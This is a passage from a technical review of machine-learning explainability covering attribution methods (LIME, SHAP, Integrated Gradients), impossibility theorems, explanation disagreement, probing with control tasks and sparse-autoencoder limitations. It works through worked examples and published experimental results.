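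Han and colleagues checked their results on two datasets. One has 2,938 World Health Organization records with 20 features for predicting life expectancy, and the other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features. For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers, then explained predictions for 100 random test cases. The sampling methods used 1,000 perturbations.

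They compared the standard implementation of each of seven methods with the framework's version, and the two gave very similar scores. As the theory predicts, on the linear life-expectancy model the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other methods they tested recovered the weights times the input.

In another experiment, the researchers altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, which should be little if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers set those features to zero. SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. The choice of perturbation therefore partly determines which method does best. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares ways of scoring explanations of tabular models, likewise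 finds that the wide choice of metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed.

These were easy models to approximate. On the credit data, logistic regression reached a test accuracy of 0.74 and all three networks reached 0.75, so the networks gained almost nothing from being nonlinear. The equivalences are proved for any model, but the experiments give little idea of how large the differences become in a strongly nonlinear network.

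### How often explanations disagree in practice

Some of the same researchers had already measured the problem that the framework addresses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign.

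Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts only those that push the output in the same direction, and a fourth measure counts only those that meet both conditions. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

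They applied six methods to models trained on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. The COMPAS data on defendants has only seven features, but for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The framework predicts this split, because only the second pair multiplies by the input.

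Disagreement was worse for text. Among the top 11 words of a news sentence, most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of scoring regions or pixels.

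The researchers also showed conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was an option, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time. They chose gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. They often justified their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, their own intuition about the features, or their habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and another 36 per cent had no way to resolve the conflict. The paper's headline figure of 86 per cent combines these two groups, which total 12 people.

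Developers can also reduce disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement between two methods is not evidence that either one answers the user's question.

### Other attempts at unification

Earlier unifications grouped the methods differently. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) credit Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work with showing that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and QII are related to SHAP. Two of those four fall outside the framework of Han and colleagues, so the later theory covers only part of the earlier one.

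Covert and colleagues unify 26 methods that measure what happens when features are missing. Three independent choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and measures the prediction. A permutation test also removes one feature at a time, but it shuffles that feature's values across the dataset and measures the loss in accuracy. The scheme therefore covers global methods such as the permutation test, which the local approximation framework does not, but it leaves out methods that rely only on gradients.

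How a feature is removed matters as much as the choice of method. For the product model at (1, 2), occlusion with zeros gives (2, 2). Suppose instead that removing a feature means averaging over its values in the data, and that both features average 1. Removing x₁ then changes nothing, because it is already at its average, while removing x₂ halves the output, so the scores are (0, 1). Now suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data, and removal means averaging only over values consistent with the remaining feature. Each feature determines the other, so removing either one changes nothing and the scores are (0, 0).

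Covert and colleagues argue for this last kind of removal because it is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It lets them interpret the scores as measures of the information that features carry. But as the example shows, a feature can then score zero even though the model multiplies by it. The framework also does little to narrow the range of possible methods. Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new ones by recombining the three choices.

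Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the comparison beyond input features to training examples and internal components. They find the same techniques in all three areas. Researchers can blank out a pixel, retrain a model without one training example, or patch one activation, and in each case measure the change in output. They can also compute Shapley values for pixels, training examples and neurons. LIME has counterparts in the other two areas. Datamodels fits a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set, and COAR does the same for components.

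The shared techniques do not yet amount to a shared theory. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesise that attribution to training data and to components is also function approximation, and they do not prove equivalences like those for input features. They acknowledge that their scheme omits some methods, including those based on sparse autoencoders. They also discuss the view that the three areas have benefited from developing separately. Their main practical suggestion is to fill gaps in one area with techniques from the others, for example by using second derivatives to study components, as researchers already do for features and training data.

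### Who chooses the neighbourhood

The local approximation framework determines the best explanation once a user has chosen a neighbourhood, a loss and a class of simple models, but it doesn't specify which neighbourhood to choose.

Learning theory offers some guidance on how wide a neighbourhood should be. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study methods that fit every local model to the same sample of m real cases. They bound the error on new cases by the error on the sample plus a term that grows as the neighbourhoods overlap less. The overlap factor in this term ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when none overlap. Wider neighbourhoods shrink this term, but a simple model fits them less well.

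Li and colleagues also warn against the common practice of adding independent noise to every feature. Real features depend on each other, so the noise can produce inputs unlike anything in the data. The local model then becomes less accurate on realistic inputs because it also has to fit the original model's erratic behaviour on unrealistic ones. These are good reasons to avoid some neighbourhoods, but they don't show that a wide neighbourhood suits a user who needs to know about very small changes, since its stable answer would describe the effect of larger ones.

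*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that attribution methods start from an unclear question. They are supposed to show which features are important, but importance is an informal idea, and nobody can interpret the result of a calculation until it is clearly linked to that idea. The paper compares importance with computability, another informal idea. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different-looking definitions of computability and proved them equivalent, which was strong evidence that they had captured the idea. Attribution methods give different results from one another, so they can't all be formal versions of the same notion of importance.

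Describing the methods as local approximations doesn't remove this objection, because they still use different neighbourhoods. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactual explanations fare better because they answer a definite question, namely what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The loan applicant who asked about a small raise also had a definite question, which implies a small neighbourhood around her current income. If she asks only which features were important, someone else still has to choose the neighbourhood.

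## When an attribution says nothing about the model

The applicant's question about a small raise is definite, but the scores she gets back may not contain the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any reasonably flexible neural network, no way of reading these scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at determining how the model behaves near the input. The proof uses two properties that people often cite as reasons to trust the methods.

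### Completeness and linearity

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. Let μ be the baseline, a distribution of reference inputs, and φⱼ the score of feature j:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, while Integrated Gradients usually uses a single reference input, such as a black image. Both methods give complete scores of (1, 1) for the earlier product model, but occlusion's scores of (2, 2) are not complete.

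Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues define it, concerns models in which the features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). A linear method gives feature j the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Together with completeness, this settles the score:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

All complete and linear methods therefore agree on models without interactions. But the formula contains only the output at the input x and an average over the baseline, so unless the baseline is close to x, the attribution doesn't depend on how the model behaves at other inputs near x.

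The proof covers the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the ones that are present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect, but have not proved, a similar result for the version that accounts for dependence between features. Covert and colleagues favour this way of removing features.

### Different models with the same score

Three models, each with a single feature, are enough to show the problem. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the feature's score is f(1) − f(0).

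| Model | Output below 0.5 | Output from 0.5 up | f(0) | f(1) | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − x | x | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | 1 + x | 2 − x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | x | x | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

Raising the feature increases the output of model A and reduces the output of model B, but its attribution score is 0 in both models. Models A and C give identical outputs when the feature is 0.5 or higher, yet its score differs between them.

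The general construction works the same way. Within a distance δ of x, the model can have any behaviour g. Outside this window, its output follows a straight line attached to the edge of g. Changing the line's slope changes the model's average output over the baseline without changing its behaviour inside the window, so for any score, some slope produces it.

This requires the baseline to put some weight outside the window, since otherwise tilting the line does not change the average. A training set with one suitable example outside the window is enough, and so is an all-zeros reference input if x is not too close to zero. The class of models the user considers possible must also include the tilted versions. This rules out linear models but allows ReLU networks of modest size, because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

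Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling. She may apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "rising", taken for the rising model on which her rule does worst. Sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "falling", for the falling model on which it does worst. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule,

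specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

There is a rising model and a falling model with the same score, so any rule based on the scores answers "falling" with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so the two sum to at most 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falling" with probability p also achieves a sum of 1.

The no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees that an explanation will fail in some neighbourhood of inputs, though not necessarily the one the user asked about. In the cases this section covers, the explanation can fail in that neighbourhood too.

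A score of zero is especially easy to misread, because a model can still depend on the feature, as models A and B do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not cover criteria that a trial either applies or drops, because it assumes features that vary continuously (Bilodeau and colleagues think the proof extends to features with more than a few values). But a criterion that affects the hazard ratio can still have a Shapley value of zero. This happens if it raises the hazard ratio when applied alone and lowers it by the same amount when applied alongside a second criterion.

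### A wrong sign without any tilting

Even a parabola can have the same problem as the tilted models, which may look contrived. Take f(x) = 2x² − x at x = 1, and let the baseline have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. (Half of the reference values could be 0.87 and the other half −0.87.) The output at 1 is 1, and the average output over the baseline is 2 × 0.75 − 0 = 1.5, so every complete and linear method gives a score of −0.5. But the slope at 1 is 4 × 1 − 1 = +3, so a user who sees the negative score and lowers the feature slightly to raise the output will reduce it instead. The score is negative because the output on the far arm of the parabola, about 2.4 at −0.87, pulls the average above 1.

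Many other coefficients produce the same disagreement. Bilodeau and colleagues consider all models of the form axⁿ − x for a fixed power n of at least 2, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for baselines like this one, the score and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and half of these models. With n = 2 and a baseline mean square of 0.75, the signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4, which has a probability of about 31 per cent. This family is too simple for the main theorem to apply, and the result is an average over models instead of a worst case.

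### How far the gradient can be trusted

The gradient of the parabola at 1 is +3, which is the right answer for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues claim a more general result. Suppose a user wants to tell whether a model's output changes by at most δε/2 or by more than δε within a distance δ of the input. For small enough δ, a rule based on the gradient does this with perfect specificity and sensitivity, but no rule based on a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat guessing.

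The result is stated as if one δ were "small enough" for the whole class of models, but the proof chooses δ after fixing the model. If δ is chosen first, a model can be flat at x and rise steeply within a distance δ, and its gradient at x is then zero, the same as a constant model's. So the gradient can also fail to distinguish models, though this is simpler to fix. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line estimate of the change in output is off by at most βδ²/2, and the gradient separates the two groups whenever δ ≤ ε/(2β). For the parabola, β is 4. Among models whose slope changes no faster than that, the gradient can distinguish output changes above 0.08 from changes below 0.04 within a distance of 0.1.

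### What happens with trained networks

A guarantee that fails in the worst case may still hold for the models people use. Training is not a random draw from all the functions a network could compute, and it might tend to produce networks whose attribution scores track their local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule this out, so they ran experiments.

They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten of them. To find the true answer for a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the input, moving that feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. One task was to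 say whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output. The other was to say whether the output depended on the feature, meaning that the output varied more than in 80 per cent of comparable trials on other inputs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every combination of dataset and task. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average of the data as its baseline than with the minimum of each feature. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks and no better than chance on others. On images, all the methods were near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which would make the slope at one point a better guide to the surrounding region. Without strong additional knowledge, they see no way to tell beforehand whether a method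 will work on a given task.

These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary training removes the problem. They are weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain, because the direction task tried only one way of reading the scores, while the theorem covers every way. The researchers followed published practice and treated a score above a threshold as advice to raise the feature. For a linear model, SHAP's score is the weight times the feature's value minus its average, so with a threshold of zero the advice is backwards for every feature below average. Integrated Gradients has the same fault when its baseline is the average but not when it is the minimum, which may partly explain why the minimum did better. Dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline would correct the advice for linear models, but it would not help with the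 parabola, where that difference is 1.

The image results are also limited to single pixels, while people who read saliency maps look at regions. A small change to one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much. Methods that perform near chance on single pixels might still identify an important region.

LIME is not safe to rely on either, even though it does better on some tables. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that both LIME and local Shapley values have fundamental limitations in detecting locally important features. These limitations remain with exact computation and independent features, so sampling error is not the cause.

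*Signal or noise?* (2026) compares attribution maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The average was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few segments of the trace should matter. One would expect this if the attribution scores depended on features of the model that hardly affect its accuracy. But the networks may also have learned different functions, in which case their maps should differ, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

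### Asking the model directly

In the direction task, the researchers found the true answer by running the network 20 times per feature. On the same tabular inputs, SHAP averaged over 500 sampled sets of features and 100 background examples. Running the network on nearby inputs is often a simpler way to answer a question about them than computing an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a method with a guarantee. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within a distance δ, sample n values of the feature at random from that range, run the model on each, and report a dependence if the output changes. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm, so specificity is 1. To bound the chance of missing a real dependence, the user needs to know that the model is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit change in the input. A change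 of size ε then can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow gap between samples, and the paper gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 0.01 and a feature range of 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of about 92 per cent. The impossibility proof for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds when the tilted models have to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Models A, B and C satisfy it with L = 1, because their outputs never change by more than 1 per unit of input.

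The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels that make up a watermark, the same tolerances require roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90 per cent sensitivity, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Existing perturbation methods often need fewer runs, but it is unclear which tasks they provably work for. The direct method also requires that someone has already specified the task.

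### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

A user without a specific question might still hope to learn something about the model from an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, made this hope precise. Before seeing the explanation, the user knows that the model belongs to some class F, such as decision trees of depth 3, and knows its output at one input x₀. Call the models that fit this knowledge F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model that would have received a different one, which leaves F_explain. (Some types of explanation are not unique. In that case, F_explain contains the models for which the given explanation is valid.)

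Ruling out a few models is not enough. For a decision tree, the gradient at x₀ is almost certainly zero. This excludes only the trees that happen to jump exactly at x₀, and the remaining trees can do practically anything elsewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore require F_explain to be less complex than F_predict, and they measure complexity by how well a class can fit random noise. Draw n inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that best matches the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average match over many such draws:

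Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

With two different inputs and outputs between −1 and 1, a class containing a single function has complexity 0, because the function's correlation with labels chosen by coin toss averages zero. The class of all constant functions has complexity ½, because a constant can match both labels when they are the same but has zero correlation with them when they differ. The class of all functions has complexity 1. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) is strictly smaller than Rₙ(F_predict).

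An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it is uninformative under this definition because it excludes no models.

The framework also covers anchors and counterfactuals, which are explanations but not attributions. An anchor is a rule that the input x₀ satisfies, such as "income above 50,000 and no debts", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x₀. Counterfactual software usually returns a nearby input that gets the other decision. A strong counterfactual is the closest such input, so every input nearer to x₀ gets the same decision as x₀.

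| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | slope and curvature are bounded; or slope is bounded and the provider attests that the gradient changes slowly throughout a region around the input |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited; or the precision is raised to 1 |
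| Ordinary counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited; or the model is Lipschitz with a known constant and the provider discloses the output at the counterfactual; or the counterfactual is strong |

The negative results for gradients, like the tilted models earlier, depend on changing a function where it isn't tested. Any differentiable function can be bent in a tiny region around x₀ to give it the required gradient at x₀. If the region is small enough, the n random inputs almost never fall in it, so the class fits noise as well as before. Bounding the slope alone doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change abruptly. Even when functions must stay very close to a straight line, the gradient is uninformative if they can have small, steep wiggles.

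SHAP scores can fail to constrain a model even though they average over large parts of the input space. With the usual way of filling in missing features, the scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample using regions small enough to avoid all those points, and still have the required average. Limiting the depth limits the number of regions, so the scores start to constrain the tree. Without a depth limit, they fail to constrain even a sum of trees that each use one feature. Such a sum has no interactions, so SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly, but this doesn't show what the feature contributes at nearby values.

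Dependence between features can also make SHAP uninformative. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal in the data, but SHAP combines one feature's value at x₀ with other values of the second, which produces inputs that never occur. A developer can change the SHAP scores by changing the model's outputs on those inputs, without changing its predictions on inputs that do occur.

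Here, an explanation is "uninformative" if it doesn't reduce the class's ability to fit a random sample, even if it reveals facts about the model. By completeness, the SHAP scores and the output at x₀ together determine the model's average output, even if the model is a deep tree. The gradient gives the exact slope at x₀, but neither fact reduces that ability. Any reduction, however small, makes an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can establish only whether an explanation carries information, and that measuring how much is the next step.

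### Who vouches for the assumptions

Like the impossibility theorem, these results depend on which models are possible, and a trained network might belong to one of the simple classes. Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers that have high accuracy and low curvature. If β is the upper bound on curvature, gradients are very informative at β = 0, where every function is linear, and become useless as β grows without limit. Nobody has worked out which values of β are low enough for practical use, so a developer who knew a network's β still could not tell whether its gradients were informative enough for a given purpose.

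In every row of the table's last column, an explanation becomes informative when it comes with a statement about many inputs, either because the whole model is simple or because someone guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a region. A perfect anchor is itself such a guarantee, but the software people use seldom provides one. Günther and colleagues doubt that local post hoc explanations in their current form are suitable for auditing or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes attaching a card to each standard explanation that describes its robustness and validity.

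A card helps only if its contents are true, and the recipient of an explanation may have reason to distrust the company that issued it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who can request decisions with their explanations, pool the answers and check them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of requests an auditor needs, and conclude that such checks are hard.

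## Reading concepts from activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for concepts in them directly instead of relying on the owner's explanations. She can use a probe if she already has a concept in mind and a sparse autoencoder if she does not. Both methods nearly always return something, but a probe can find a concept that doesn't affect the output, and a sparse autoencoder can produce a sensible list of features that aren't the ones the model uses.

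### What a probe's accuracy shows

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained a probe to predict a word's part of speech from its activations in ELMo, an early language model. The training data covered about 40,000 sentences and paired each word's activations h at one layer with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe computes 45 scores, Ah + b, and turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b until the correct tags get high probabilities. On sentences not used in training, the probe chose the correct tag for 97.2 per cent of words.

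A probe's success at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's activations doesn't show that ELMo computes parts of speech or uses them. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word can learn its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

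Even if the network computes the tags, its later layers may not use them. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and the network's output is 3h₁. A probe can identify nouns from h₂ with perfect accuracy, but setting h₂ to zero would not change the output.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

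| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe does almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably do so. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first.

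*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control attributes to the probe some accuracy that comes from the activations. A probe can learn random tags only from activations that identify each word, so selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, depends on both the probe and the activations. The paper's own probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

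Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

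Researchers can also use controls to find the chance level. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, predicted properties of everyday concepts from BERT's input embeddings, the activations before its first layer. On one dataset the score was 0.25, close to the 0.27 they got by predicting the properties from themselves. With shuffled properties it was 0.10, and with random noise 0.01. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly as good as the real ones, which their results don't support. Still, a researcher who took zero as the chance level would overestimate what the embeddings contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing probing results with those from a random network also removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

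### Removing a concept to see whether the model uses it

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by deleting it. They train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction w of length 1, removal means replacing h with

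h − (w·h)w

so that w·h becomes zero. They then feed the altered activations into the rest of the model and measure the damage. Any deletion might do some harm, so they also delete the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
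|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can identify the starts of phrases from a model's activations far better than chance, but removing that information does not hurt the model's word prediction. Part-of-speech information clearly matters, since removing it hurts prediction much more than removing random directions does. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt prediction.

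They also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence in that row is weak. The method deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. When the researchers gave the model back the correct relation labels and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the deletion had removed other information too. The same procedure restored accuracy completely for the 12 parts of speech.

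The result for phrase starts also covers only words that BERT could see, whereas BERT mostly learned by guessing hidden ones. On hidden words, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which a test at the last layer would miss.

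### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and this kind of deletion both treat concepts as directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that linear subspaces of a network's activations encode concepts. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction v. The product v·h then measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and adding a positive multiple of v to h makes the concept stronger.

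A successful linear probe supports only the claim about measuring, and only weakly, because a linear probe also learned 71 per cent of Hewitt and Liang's random tags. To test the other claim, researchers have to add the direction and see what the model does, which they call steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

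The hypothesis may also hold for only some concepts. The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent because a line has two ends. If a model stores a concept in a curved or otherwise nonlinear way, deleting every linear trace of it may leave information that later layers can still use.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Sparse autoencoders need a stronger version of the hypothesis, because they try to describe a whole layer at once. The standard design has two steps. An encoder computes the strengths from the activations, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild them:

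z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, D, c and b to minimise the objective given earlier, which is the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The columns of D must have a fixed length, usually 1, or training could shrink the penalty just by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

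This objective recovers the model's own features only if the model represents concepts as directions that add together, few concepts are active at once, and concepts vary independently enough for training to separate them.

For an example where the last assumption fails, suppose a network represents two concepts along perpendicular unit directions u and v, and they always occur together at strength 1, so their joint contribution to the activations is u + v. A sparse autoencoder can learn u and v separately and give each a strength of 1, which adds 2 to the penalty. Or it can learn one merged direction, (u + v)/√2, and give it a strength of √2, which adds about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so training favours the merged feature because its penalty is lower. A limit on the number of active features also favours merging, because it replaces two active features with one.

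Something similar happens when one concept implies another. Let a stand for "animal" and b for "dog", again as perpendicular unit directions, so that a text about cats contributes a and a text about dogs contributes a + b. With the correct features, a and b, the sparsity penalty is 1 for the cat text and 2 for the dog text. With a and the merged direction (a + b)/√2, the penalty is still 1 for the cat text but only 1.41 for the dog text. Training therefore favors an "animal" feature that is inactive on dogs. Anyone who labels this feature by reading the texts that activate it will probably call it "animals" and not notice that it misses dogs. Researchers call this fault feature absorption, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the method's known problems.

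### Tests on features that researchers invented

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation. The features occurred independently of each other, and the sparse autoencoders also had 3,200 directions, with a target of 20 active at once. These conditions are probably more favourable than those in any real model.

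When all features were equally common, three of four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as fairly good. But one of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9 per cent. A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

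How well sparse autoencoders recover features seems to depend heavily on the size of the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) also used artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly for a middle range of λ. The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't tell where between 2 and 32 features per dimension the method starts to fail, or whether that ratio causes the failure.

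### Tests on real and random networks

In real models, researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures such as automated interpretability, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and an accurate prediction counts as evidence that the feature is meaningful.

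Heap and colleagues tested this measure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When the researchers replaced each word's input embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell to near chance, so the measure does not give everything a high score.

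Sparse autoencoders may find features in random networks partly because the input embeddings are already sparse sums of directions. If an embedding is h = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so a sparse autoencoder can find them even if W is random. The nonlinear steps complicate this, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make activations sparser. They leave open whether this added sparsity or the sparsity of the inputs matters more.

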